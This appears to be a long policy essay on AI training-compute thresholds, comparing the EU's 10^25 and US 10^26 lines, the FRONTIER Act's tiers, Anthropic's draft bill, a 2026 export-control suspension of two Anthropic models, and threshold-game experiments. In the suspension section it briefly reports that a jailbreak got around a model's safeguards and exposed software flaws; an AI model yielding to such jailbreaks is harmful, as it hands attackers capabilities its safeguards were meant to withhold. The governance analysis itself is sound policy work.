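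The FRONTIER Act also appears to contain a leftover from an earlier version. It numbers its definitions from 1 to 22 but elsewhere refers to them by letter. For example, it defines a frontier model in paragraph 12 but cites that definition as "subsection (l)", the twelfth letter. California labels its definitions with letters, so the mismatch fits the other similarities, though it doesn't prove that someone started from a Californian text.

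Besides setting the 10^26 threshold, the order required reports on large computing clusters, which it defined by their top speed, 10^20 operations per second. A 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress, S. 5616, copied this definition almost word for word for a "covered data center" and wrote the number out in full.

Drafters save time by copying a definition that another legislature has already debated, and lawyers will already know how to read it. A drafter with no interest in coordinating with anyone could copy 10^26 for these reasons. Copying can still create a focal point, but it doesn't show that the drafters were trying to coordinate.

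The order set two equally round thresholds in the same sentence, 10^26 and 10^23, but California and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors chose to copy only the first. Perhaps they wanted to regulate only general-purpose models, or perhaps the lower threshold would have covered too many laboratories.

Roundness explains even less, because 10^25 is just as round as 10^26 and the EU chose it. SB 1047 also used 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuned models, which shows that drafters will choose a less round number when they have a reason to.

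Lobbying shaped these laws, but in the clearest example, California's SB 53, it didn't change the compute threshold. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the bill's backers responded to opponents by raising the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, dropping a requirement for independent audits, excluding foundation models below the compute threshold, and removing the attorney general's power to adjust who counted as a covered developer. Both sides treated 10^26 as given while they bargained over nearly everything around it. This fits Schelling's idea of a focal point, a shared reference point that narrows what people argue about. The same pattern would also be expected if neither side thought the number mattered much, because the revenue test would mostly determine who faced the heavier duties.

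Companies also lobby for matching rules. On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a proposal for a federal law that would adopt the main state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, and then prevent states from making their own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the plan, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". A developer that already complies with laws using the 10^26 threshold in three states has good reason to want the same threshold in federal law. Lobbying and coordination are largely compatible explanations here, since the company lobbies because it gains when governments' rules match.

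The simplest explanation for the early copies is that 10^26 bound almost nobody, so in 2023 and 2024 a legislator could adopt it without giving any company an immediate reason to complain about its current models. The same explanation works for South Korea, which could have followed either Europe or the United States and chose the American number. Its choice is the best candidate for convergence between governments, but it also spared the country's own developers, whose models were much smaller. Officials would have chosen 10^26 whether they wanted to match the United States or only to protect local companies.

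By 2026 this explanation was weaker. Leading models had passed 10^26, some by a wide margin, yet the sponsors of the new federal bills kept the number and added revenue and spending tests. If they had only wanted to bind few companies, 10^27 would have been the obvious replacement. This suggests that 10^26 had become the expected starting point, at least among American lawmakers, and that they would have had to justify changing it. But the added tests also gave the sponsors less reason to raise the number.

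There is better evidence that the states wanted to match one another in general. IAPP calls New York's amendment an example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states follow California, and Dunne thinks the three state laws look "intentionally coordinated". Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, regard the "overwhelming convergence" of the first two laws as more important than their differences. But New York's original version already used 10^26, the one part of the definition on which the two states had agreed from the start, so the amendment didn't have to change it. Among other changes, the amendment replaced tests based on the cost of computing with California's revenue test.

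Borrowed drafting probably explains how 10^26 spread, and the small number of companies affected explains why so few people objected. A wish to match existing rules partly explains why the number persisted after 2025. This makes 10^26 a modest focal point within one country. The main evidence against a stronger effect is that negotiators in Brussels chose a threshold ten times lower, even though they knew the American number from an order that had made headlines around the world weeks earlier.

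Europe, South Korea and several American states all chose to decide which models to regulate by counting the operations used in training, though some added tests of revenue. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists other possible criteria, including benchmark scores, revenue, numbers of users, kinds of use and numbers of parameters. The choice to count operations may be a stronger focal point than either 10^25 or 10^26.

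### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The FRONTIER Act reuses the 10^26 threshold and adds a new way of sorting companies by size. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained one or started to. All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents.

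Two higher tiers are based on revenue and AI development spending. A "large" frontier developer, counting its affiliates, has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. It would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for an annual independent audit. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, and would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to continually assess whether its safeguards are adequate. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* puts the maximum fine for breaking these rules at $1 million per violation per day. In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model from a developer in any tier, and defying the order would carry a fine of up to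 $10 million per violation per day.

These figures are totals over 36 months, so the yearly amounts are lower. The lower revenue test works out to less than $17 million a year, compared with California's $500 million in a single year, so whether a company counts as large will usually depend on the spending test. For example, a company that earns $20 million a year and spends $400 million a year on development would reach $60 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in spending after three years. If it had trained a model above 10^26, it would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act but not under SB 53.

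This structure makes the exact placement of the compute threshold matter much less. A single threshold separates companies with no duties from companies with all of them, so setting it too high or too low can do serious harm. With tiers, a small company that crosses 10^26 faces some reporting, and the heaviest duties fall on firms that can plainly afford them. The bill would also let a Commerce Department official raise the compute number, though not lower it. But tiers are harder to remember than one number. Anyone who wants to know whether a rival faces the same duties needs its revenue and spending as well as its training compute, and private companies publish few such figures.

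### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, brought the European threshold of 10^25 operations into the American debate. Its proposals, called the Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Nine months earlier Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, which set its threshold at 10^26. An earlier Anthropic proposal, described in PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, used revenue of about $100 million or spending of about $1 billion a year to decide which companies were covered.

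The new framework bases its thresholds on the company's "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models". It also says that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall over time, and that a test based on capabilities might then make sense. Its argument is about risk and doesn't mention matching Europe. Anthropic didn't keep 10^26, the common American number, so it apparently thought a lower threshold was worth the loss of uniformity, at least as an opening proposal.

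The number attracted little attention until October. On October 16 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill, and published the text. A company spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represented the proposals in the framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The next day David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the bill on X in a post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He acknowledged that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of the post.

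Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had again called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks said that 10^25 was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOPs that leading models use. He argued that compliance costs would be harder for smaller developers to bear, which would help established companies. His comparison depends on the 10^27 figure, which is an estimate because developers rarely publish how much compute their models use.

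The draft very probably uses Sacks's figure of 10^25. That figure matches the framework, and Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the draft a "translation of those ideas into legislative language" in a statement quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The evidence on whether the draft includes the revenue and spending tests is less direct. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes them to the framework and doesn't list them among the bill's own terms. Cimino also said that the draft left out some of what the company wants in law, though he didn't suggest that it covered a wider range of companies.

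If the draft keeps those tests, Sacks's objection is much weaker than the factor of 100 suggests. A start-up that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, earns $40 million a year and spends $300 million would be three times over the compute line, but it would have no duties under the framework because it meets neither money test. Sacks can partly answer that he said "eventually", since some start-ups will grow. But a start-up that has grown to earn $500 million a year from AI is hard to describe as a small developer that can't afford a safety report.

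The objection has more force for established companies that aren't close to the frontier. A large software firm might earn $2 billion a year from products that use AI and train its own model with 3 × 10^25 operations. The framework would cover that firm, but the American laws based on 10^26 would not. Since 10^25 operations cost $12 million to $16 million in chip rental at the prices given earlier, almost any company with enough revenue to meet the revenue test could afford to cross the compute threshold. In most cases, coverage would then depend on how much a company earns from AI rather than how large a model it trains.

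Anthropic's framework also isn't stricter for every company, despite its lower compute threshold. The young company in the FRONTIER Act example, which has $20 million in annual revenue and spends $400 million a year, would fall outside the framework even if it trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twenty times the framework's threshold. The same company would have duties under SB 53 and more duties under the FRONTIER Act.

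Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates thought the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it set no standards or licensing for outside evaluators and made a dangerous model much harder to block. To block one, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Anthropic agreed on October 20 to rewrite the part that would override state laws. In the reactions Stanciuc reports, nobody complained that 10^25 was too high or too low.

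The figures of $1 billion and 50 people have a history much like that of 10^26. Cimino said that Anthropic had taken them directly from California law, and they also appear in the FRONTIER Act. He conceded that it was probably time to revisit them. The newsletter's author calls them a compromise between people who wanted lower figures and an industry that wanted higher ones, but thinks they were always too high and that recent incidents show how much they would miss. Cimino's account is unusually direct evidence that a drafter chose a number because it was already in a law. Yet in the same set of proposals, Anthropic departed from California's number for compute. Drafters seem to follow precedent only when nobody involved has a strong view about the number.

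### Two numbers side by side

Europe uses 10^25 and the United States uses 10^26, so there is no single established threshold. Neither government has adopted the other's number in three years, which raises the question of how much the difference harms them.

A developer can comply with both the European threshold of 10^25 and the American threshold of 10^26, because every model above the higher threshold is also above the lower one. The difference between the thresholds therefore causes fewer problems than the comparison with driving on the left or right suggests, since drivers who follow different rules can collide. Meta, whose largest Llama 3.1 model falls between the two thresholds, can do the extra work for Europe without breaking any American rule. The largest models, which worry both governments most, are above both thresholds.

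In the earlier example of a strict and a lenient regulator, each got 2 for matching on its own favourite number, 1 for matching on the other's and nothing otherwise. Suppose instead that each gets x when both keep to their own favourites. If the lenient regulator stays at 10^26, the strict one gets 1 by moving there or x by staying at 10^25. The lenient one faces the same choice if the strict one stays at 10^25. If x is less than 1, each would rather switch than differ, and a cue that points to one of the numbers can lead both to choose it. If x is more than 1, neither will switch, however prominent the other's number becomes.

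For duties such as publishing reports, x is probably above 1. Each government gets the coverage it wants, and the companies bear most of the cost of dealing with two systems. That would explain why the two numbers have lasted, so their survival is weak evidence about whether governments could agree on a common threshold if they needed one.

The answer could change if the rule were a ban or a cap on training. A company that finds a report burdensome will usually write it anyway, while one that can't train a model in Europe might train it in the United States. Each government's limit would then be only as effective as the other's, and x would fall. Having two official numbers would become an obstacle, because each side could defend its own as the established one. Europe's number is in a statute that applies in 27 countries, and the American number is in three state laws, which cover the place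 where most of the leading developers work.

Splitting the difference would also be awkward. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 10^25 and 10^26 is about 3.2 × 10^25, which is harder to remember than either. Negotiators would probably choose one of the existing thresholds and compensate the other side, perhaps with lighter duties for models between the two thresholds or a revenue test that exempts smaller companies.

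Anthropic's proposal brings a small version of this problem into American politics. Until June 2026, 10^26 was the only serious candidate for a member of Congress who wanted a compute threshold. Now 10^25 is another, and its supporters can point out that most large developers already meet it in order to sell in Europe. That is a fair reply to Sacks for exporters, but not for companies that sell only in the United States. Now that 10^26 is no longer the automatic choice, people who want lighter regulation also have a reason to propose a third number, such as 10^27.

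## Fixed lines compared with flexible standards

The choice between 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 matters only if the law should contain a number. A legislature could instead forbid any model that poses an unreasonable risk and let officials decide which models those are. Legal theorists call a test a rule if lawmakers fix its content in advance, and a standard if someone applies it by judgement in each case. A 55-mile-an-hour speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard.

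Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the two by who bears the cost of working out what the law requires, and when. For a rule, lawmakers bear it before anyone acts, because they have to study the activity and choose the limit. A standard costs less to write but more to use, because everyone who wants to comply has to predict what a court will think reasonable, and the court then has to investigate each case afresh. A rule is therefore worth the initial cost when the same question will come up often.

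Suppose, with invented figures, that a proper study of where to set a fixed limit costs $10 million. Checking one model against that limit costs $10,000, compared with $500,000 to judge it under a flexible standard. The limit saves $490,000 per model, which covers the cost of the study by the 21st model.

By that arithmetic, a rule seems poorly suited to the largest AI models, because few companies train them, the models differ a great deal, and $500,000 is small compared with the cost of a training run, which is more than $100 million. But every smaller developer also needs to know whether the law applies to it, and with a limit of 10^26 it can usually find out by multiplying three numbers. Under a standard of unreasonable risk, a start-up might have to pay a lawyer and a team of testers to learn that its model was not a concern.

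In Kaplow's comparison, the extra work of writing a rule in advance produces a well-chosen limit. The drafters of the American order gave no reason for 10^26, and later drafters copied it, so they may all have gained a rule that is easy to apply without studying where to set the limit. Skipping that study is worthwhile only if the number happens to be roughly right.

Kaplow also expected rules to guide behaviour better, because people can easily find out what a rule requires before they act. A developer that can't tell what an official will decide may ignore a standard or, if it is cautious, hold back models that the official would have allowed.

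He treated this question of timing as separate from complexity. Lawmakers can write a rule with many conditions and still settle them all in advance, as the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act did when they combined operations, revenue and spending. So a rule doesn't have to be crude, although each added condition makes it a weaker focal point.

### Applying a rule when it gives the wrong answer

Any rule that is simple enough to remember will sometimes be wrong. A drinking age of 21 is over-inclusive, because it stops responsible 20-year-olds from drinking, and under-inclusive, because it lets irresponsible 30-year-olds drink. Schauer (1991) made such errors central to his account of rules in *Playing by the Rules*, but he didn't think they made a rule defective, as DeCew explains in a review of the book. People treat a generalization as a rule when they follow it even in cases where its purpose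 would support a different result. A bar that serves every 20-year-old who seems sensible is applying a test of good sense instead of the age limit.

A threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute would cover a very large model that turns out to be harmless and miss a small one trained to design viruses. Legal researchers at LawAI point out that a single threshold can make both errors at once, as older large models prove safe and better methods make smaller ones dangerous.

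One reason to follow a rule even when it is plainly mistaken, according to Schauer, is that rules divide authority among decision-makers. A fixed limit leaves more authority with the legislature and less with the official who applies the law. A supporter of the 10^26 threshold can admit that a well-informed official would do better in many cases and still oppose giving officials that choice, since nobody knows who will hold the job in five years.

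Coordination is another reason to keep to a fixed line, because five parties who each correct a rule's mistakes as they see them will often correct it differently.

### Five judges and one number

Take the two regulators and three companies from the beginning. Suppose each decides for itself whether a model is dangerous, each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All five agree when all are right or all are wrong:

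0.9^5 + 0.1^5 ≈ 0.59

Five good judges therefore disagree about 41% of the models they assess. Now suppose they instead use a published compute figure, which gives the right answer for only 80% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones. They then always agree, apart from occasional disputes over how to count compute. The table shows how often each method produces the result the parties might need.

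| Result | Each party judges for itself | All five use the figure |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree about a model | 59% | nearly 100% |
| All five recognize a dangerous model | 59% | 80% |
| At least three recognize it | 99% | 80% |
| At least one recognizes it | 99.999% | 80% |
| Nobody raises a false alarm about a harmless model | 59% | 80% |

The less accurate method does better when all five have to act together. If the three companies will pause only when they expect everybody else to pause, one dissenter can prevent the pause. They succeed 80% of the time using the figure, compared with 59% using the more accurate method.

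The figure does much worse than independent judgment when one alarm is enough, for example because either regulator could keep the model off a market that the developer can't do without. Five independent judges would all miss a dangerous model only once in 100,000 times, while five judges using the figure would all miss it one time in five. However, 41% of harmless models would also draw an objection from at least one independent judge.

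Most situations lie somewhere between these two. Let M be the cost of one party's mistake, D the cost of each failure to agree, and e the share of models that the figure gets wrong. Separate judgement costs 0.5M + 0.41D per model on average, and the figure costs 5eM. The figure is better when

e < 0.1 + 0.08 × D/M

If disagreement does no harm, the figure has to be at least as accurate as the judges. An error rate of 20% becomes acceptable once a disagreement does about 1.2 times as much harm as one party's mistake. That ratio is plausible for regulators who want to rely on each other's test reports. It is much less plausible for a model that could help somebody start a pandemic, because the harm from a mistake, M, is then enormous compared with the benefit of agreeing.

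The figure assumes that mistakes are independent, which favors its conclusion. Real regulators and companies read the same test results and talk to the same experts, so they would tend to be right or wrong together. If all five accept a shared report half the time, and that report is also right 90% of the time, all five recognize a dangerous model about 75% of the time, which is close to the figure's 80%.

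The five parties would do better than under either method if they bound themselves to accept a majority vote. They would always act together and, as the majority row shows, be right 99% of the time. They wouldn't need a number, because they would have an institution whose decisions they all accepted. Courts and regulators fill this role inside a country, which makes standards far more workable there. Rival governments have no such institution above them, so a published number has its greatest advantage between countries.

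### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, in the best-known defence of compute thresholds, give them a much smaller role. In their two-step scheme, the threshold would only select models for testing, and safeguards would generally depend on the results. The first step would show regulators which developers might be creating large-scale risks and make those developers spend a suitable amount on understanding the risks. A regulator could require some precautions as soon as a model crossed the threshold, but the developer should be able to drop them if they proved unnecessary.

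A filter for choosing which models to scrutinize has to work early and cheaply, so training compute suits the job better than capability tests do. The number of users is also unsuitable, because nobody knows it until the model is on sale. Heim and Koessler add that a company that rents out chips could confirm how much compute a developer used without learning the developer's secrets. Using less compute to avoid scrutiny also tends to make the model less capable, and so less risky.

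Suppose, again with invented figures, that developers release 1,000 new models in a year, five of them dangerous, and that a thorough test costs $1 million per model. Testing every model would cost $1 billion. If a compute threshold limited testing to the 20 largest models, including four of the dangerous ones, the cost would fall to $20 million. The tests would clear the 16 harmless models that the threshold wrongly included, but nobody would test the fifth dangerous model, which is below the threshold.

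A second stage of judgement can therefore correct over-inclusion but not under-inclusion, which is a reason to set the threshold lower for a filter than for a ban. If a lower threshold covers 100 models, the regulator can pay another $80 million for a better chance of finding the fifth. Heim and Koessler accept that the threshold will miss some small models, and would leave part of that problem to other laws.

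This defence does not depend on focal points. A regulator would have the same reason to filter by compute if there were no other governments, and it could set the threshold by weighing the cost of tests against the danger of the models it would miss. It should then use whichever number came out best, even one that isn't round, such as 3.7 × 10^25.

Treating the threshold as a focal point adds reasons to pick a round number and to care which number other governments picked. It also gives the threshold a use that the filter argument doesn't, which is to mark where companies that distrust one another can expect their rivals to hold back. These aims conflict when circumstances change. A filter should move whenever the best place for it moves, but each move makes the threshold somewhat less useful as a focal point, because everybody has to learn the new number and expect the others to have learned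 it too.

### Judging the risk directly

In his 2024 message vetoing California's SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked whether regulators should rely on the cost and number of computations or "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors."

The bill's drafters had earlier tried to combine the two. One version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model that its developer expected to be about as capable as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. According to Zvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, an amendment removed the second test and added a requirement that the training cost more than $100 million. The old wording would have covered a developer that used more efficient methods to match such a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, but the developer would have had to judge its model's capability to know it was covered. The new wording was easier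 to apply but left the bill more open to Newsom's objection.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in Transformer soon after the veto, replies that somebody still has to decide which models to evaluate. On this view, a threshold mainly protects small developers, because testing every new model for dangerous abilities would heavily burden start-ups, and only the largest companies could easily afford it. It proposes setting the threshold just above the compute used to train existing models, testing the next generation, and raising the threshold if nothing dangerous turns up.

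That answer is persuasive about whom to test, but it works less well for some of what SB 1047 required. The bill required developers of covered models to be able to shut them down, and this requirement applied because of a model's compute and cost, without any finding that the model was dangerous. Transformer itself says restrictions should depend on test results, and accepts that compute is a poor guide to harms such as racial bias or nonconsensual sexual images.

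Dean Ball makes a broader criticism in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He borrows the political scientist James C. Scott's idea that states impose simple measures on a complicated world so that they can administer it. After the revolution, for example, France's rulers replaced inconsistent local units with standard ones, including the kilogram. Ball thinks western policymakers embraced compute thresholds very quickly and for much the same reason.

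The kilogram is a difficult example for critics of arbitrary lines, because traders from different towns gained a great deal from a shared unit even though its size was arbitrary. The analogy is weaker for compute thresholds, since a kilogram only has to be the same everywhere, while a compute threshold also has to pick out dangerous models reasonably well.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked experts about 98 statements on thresholds. They generally agreed that AI governance needs several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, and that more than one group should help set them. They disagreed about what role training compute should play.

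### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan have proposed regulating by company rather than by model. There are good arguments for this. Much of what makes a developer safe or unsafe applies to the whole company, such as how well it secures its computers and whether employees can report problems. A thief who gets into its network can take several models at once. A company-wide duty also continues between training runs, and nobody has to decide whether a heavily modified model counts as a new one.

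But the law still has to specify which companies it covers. The FRONTIER Act's first threshold for large developers is $1 billion of development spending over three years. That is a round number, like the 10^26 compute threshold, and no easier to derive from the danger. A company that spends $990 million is hardly safer than one that spends $1.01 billion. Accountants can also disagree about whether spending on a chip that runs both a chatbot and an online shop counts as AI development.

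The venture-capital firm a16z prefers thresholds based on revenue. It argues that lawmakers often write cost and compute thresholds to spare small companies, and that these fail to do so because a small company can train an expensive model. The firm invests in start-ups and so has an interest in exempting them, but its point about small companies is sound. California's legislators added a revenue test to SB 53 for a similar purpose, as the State Assembly's analysis of the bill explains.

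Revenue is a better measure of whether a company can afford to comply with regulation than of whether it might cause a disaster. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the FRONTIER Act, objects that a company in its research stage could spend well over $10 billion before it sold anything. The bill wouldn't class that company as very large, because that tier requires both high revenue and high spending. It wouldn't class it as large either, so the company's only regular duties would be the basic reports required of every frontier developer. King would let a company qualify for the top tier on either revenue or spending.

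Spending and revenue thresholds are rules in Kaplow's sense, with the same strengths and weaknesses as a compute threshold. They suit duties that concern the whole company. They are probably worse focal points, because rivals can rarely see a private company's accounts.

### Europe's presumption and its two exceptions

European lawmakers tried to get the benefits of both approaches by making their number a starting assumption. The legal test in the AI Act is whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning roughly that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. That is a standard. The 10^25 threshold tells everyone what the answer will be unless somebody shows otherwise. The procedure in Articles 51 and 52 works like this:

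1. A developer trains a model with more than 10^25 operations, or learns that it will. The law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks.
2. The developer may send arguments with the notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission rejects them, the model keeps its classification and the heavier duties.
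3. For a model below 10^25, the Commission may designate it as posing systemic risk anyway, either on its own initiative or after a warning from an independent scientific panel. It considers such things as the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users.
4. The developer of a designated model can ask the Commission to think again, at the earliest six months later and only with new reasons.

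The second step deals with over-inclusion and the third with under-inclusion, so the European scheme can correct errors that a simple filter cannot. The burden of proof is on the developer to show that a model above the line is an exception, and on the Commission to justify including a model below it.

Schauer's bar is a useful warning here. If the Commission accepted half of all rebuttals, a developer could learn very little from the threshold about how a rival's model would be treated. If it accepted one in 50, the threshold would work almost like a plain rule. The word "exceptionally" suggests that lawmakers wanted something close to the second case.

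Exceptions also weaken a focal point less when one body makes them in public. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so every developer can see the same result. In the earlier example, the five parties would all rely on one body's public decision instead of their own private opinions.

### A number first and licensed judgement afterwards

The FRONTIER Act uses compute and money tests to determine which companies outsiders examine, and in the top tier the examination requires judgement. A large developer's auditor only checks that the company follows its own safety framework, while a very large developer also needs a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess the framework itself.

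According to King, the developer chooses its verifier and must give it access to company records and operations. The verifier judges whether the framework, the safeguards and the way the company is run adequately reduce catastrophic risk. Every six months, it sends its assessment to the developer and a senior Commerce official at the same time, so the company can't soften a bad report before the government sees it.

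"Adequately" is a standard, and verifiers may interpret it differently. Suppose the department licenses five verifiers, each of which judges a framework correctly 90% of the time. The chance that at least one would approve an inadequate framework is 41%, and the developer chooses which verifier to hire. The developer may not know at first which verifiers are lenient, but it could probably guess after a few years of published decisions or industry gossip.

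King expects competition to help, since no developer wants a verifier known to be slow or incompetent, and the department can revoke the licence of one that does biased or careless work. But a reputation for leniency could also attract customers, so whether competition helps depends largely on how closely the department supervises verifiers. Still, a small group of licensed verifiers working to common criteria should disagree less than officials and companies who each use their own criteria.

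The compute threshold in this system can also miss dangerous models. If a developer learned to build an equally dangerous model with 6 × 10^25 operations, that model would not trigger verification. King would therefore also apply the law to models that score high on a government-approved benchmark, which would give the FRONTIER Act something similar to Europe's designation process.

### The June 2026 suspension

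On June 12, 2026, the US government stopped the use of two AI models without any published line. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the company needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter, quoted in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, also threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, the company had about 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't separate foreign users from Americans in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

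National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. One of the powers Lutnick cited lets the department demand a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that a product will reach foreign military intelligence. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he named China and Russia among the countries of concern. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he didn't explain which military uses the models made possible.

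Anthropic learned how officials would apply the words "unacceptable risk" only after it had released the models. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others. It believed the government issued the directive because of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that had uncovered only minor software flaws which other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models through a clear process set out in law. It complied with the directive but warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases.

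Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem minor, and officials may have known more than they wrote. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown thinks that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for its worry. It also finds the order's reach unprecedented, since it covered every foreign person in every country.

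On June 26 Lutnick let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the licence terms and the list of organisations at any time. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, saying in a public statement that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026). In return, Anthropic had agreed to find and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on future releases, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). None of these promises includes a number or a test that another developer could use.

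Other developers therefore knew that the government might step in, but couldn't tell how dangerous a model had to be before it did. At the White House's request, OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners, and said that this shouldn't become the usual arrangement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

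Congress also had trouble learning the reasons. In a letter, Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) asked the department what facts supported its finding and whether it had followed the notice procedure in the export law. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). One of Anthropic's customers had already sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

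Still, the episode doesn't clearly support a compute threshold. Discretion let the government act within hours on a report about one jailbreak, which no legislature could have done. It also let officials release Mythos 5 to trusted users while Fable 5 stayed offline. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so their training compute is identical and a compute threshold couldn't separate them.

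A different kind of fixed line might have helped. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials have identified the technical features that worry them, the department could publish a control showing all developers which thresholds concern it. Rival developers could then plan around a published rule instead of the secretary's private judgement. The control would have to describe what a model can do with its safeguards in place and how hard those safeguards are to get around.

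## What experiments and older international lines show

A published line shows developers where to stop but doesn't give them a reason to. Some of the best evidence on when people do stop comes from experiments on climate change in which groups had to pay to avoid a disaster.

### A shared loss at 150 chips

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each player had €11 and could buy up to 20 chips for a common pool, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips at the end, every player lost €15. Each player also had €20 that they couldn't spend on chips, so nobody would lose their own money. The chips represented cuts in emissions and the €15 loss represented a catastrophe, though the instructions didn't mention the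 climate.

Before buying, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw these figures, but nobody had to stick to them. After five practice rounds with other partners, each group played once for real money.

The obvious way for ten players to reach 150 is to buy 15 chips each. Those chips cost a player €6 and pay that player back €0.75, a net cost of €5.25. Without the €15 loss, this would be a prisoner's dilemma. Each player would do €5.25 better by buying nothing, whatever the others did, yet each would end up with €12.50 if everyone bought 15 chips and €11 if nobody bought any. The table shows one player's result with the loss included.

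| | The other nine buy 15 chips each | The other nine buy none |
|---|---|---|
| You buy 15 chips | €12.50 | −€9.25 |
| You buy none | €2.75 | −€4.00 |

With the threshold, a player does better by buying if the others buy, and worse if they don't. This turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, much like the stag hunt. Pledges are useful in such a game because a player who believes the others' pledges does better by keeping their own.

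Eight of the ten groups reached 150. In each of the other two, one player had bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. Another ten groups knew the threshold but were told only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten succeeded. People apparently don't need to agree on how bad a disaster would be if they know exactly where it starts, though even the smallest loss in this game was nearly twice the cost of avoiding it.

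When players knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, the average pool fell to 77 chips, about half as many as before. The average was 80 in ten further groups whose players also didn't know the exact loss. Sixteen of these 20 groups contributed so little that the loss was certain, and the other four faced at least an 80% chance of it. A spinning wheel then set the threshold, and all four lost.

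### Why a wide range undoes cooperation

If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the pool already holds somewhat more than 100, buying one more €1 chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the player who buys it, and the chip pays back another €0.05, so the player spends €1 to gain €0.20. The chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

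More generally, if the threshold could be anywhere in a range of w chips, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/w. Buying it pays when

15/w + 0.05 ≥ 1

so the range can be no wider than about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction. They ran three new versions with narrower ranges and compared them with two sets of results from 2012.

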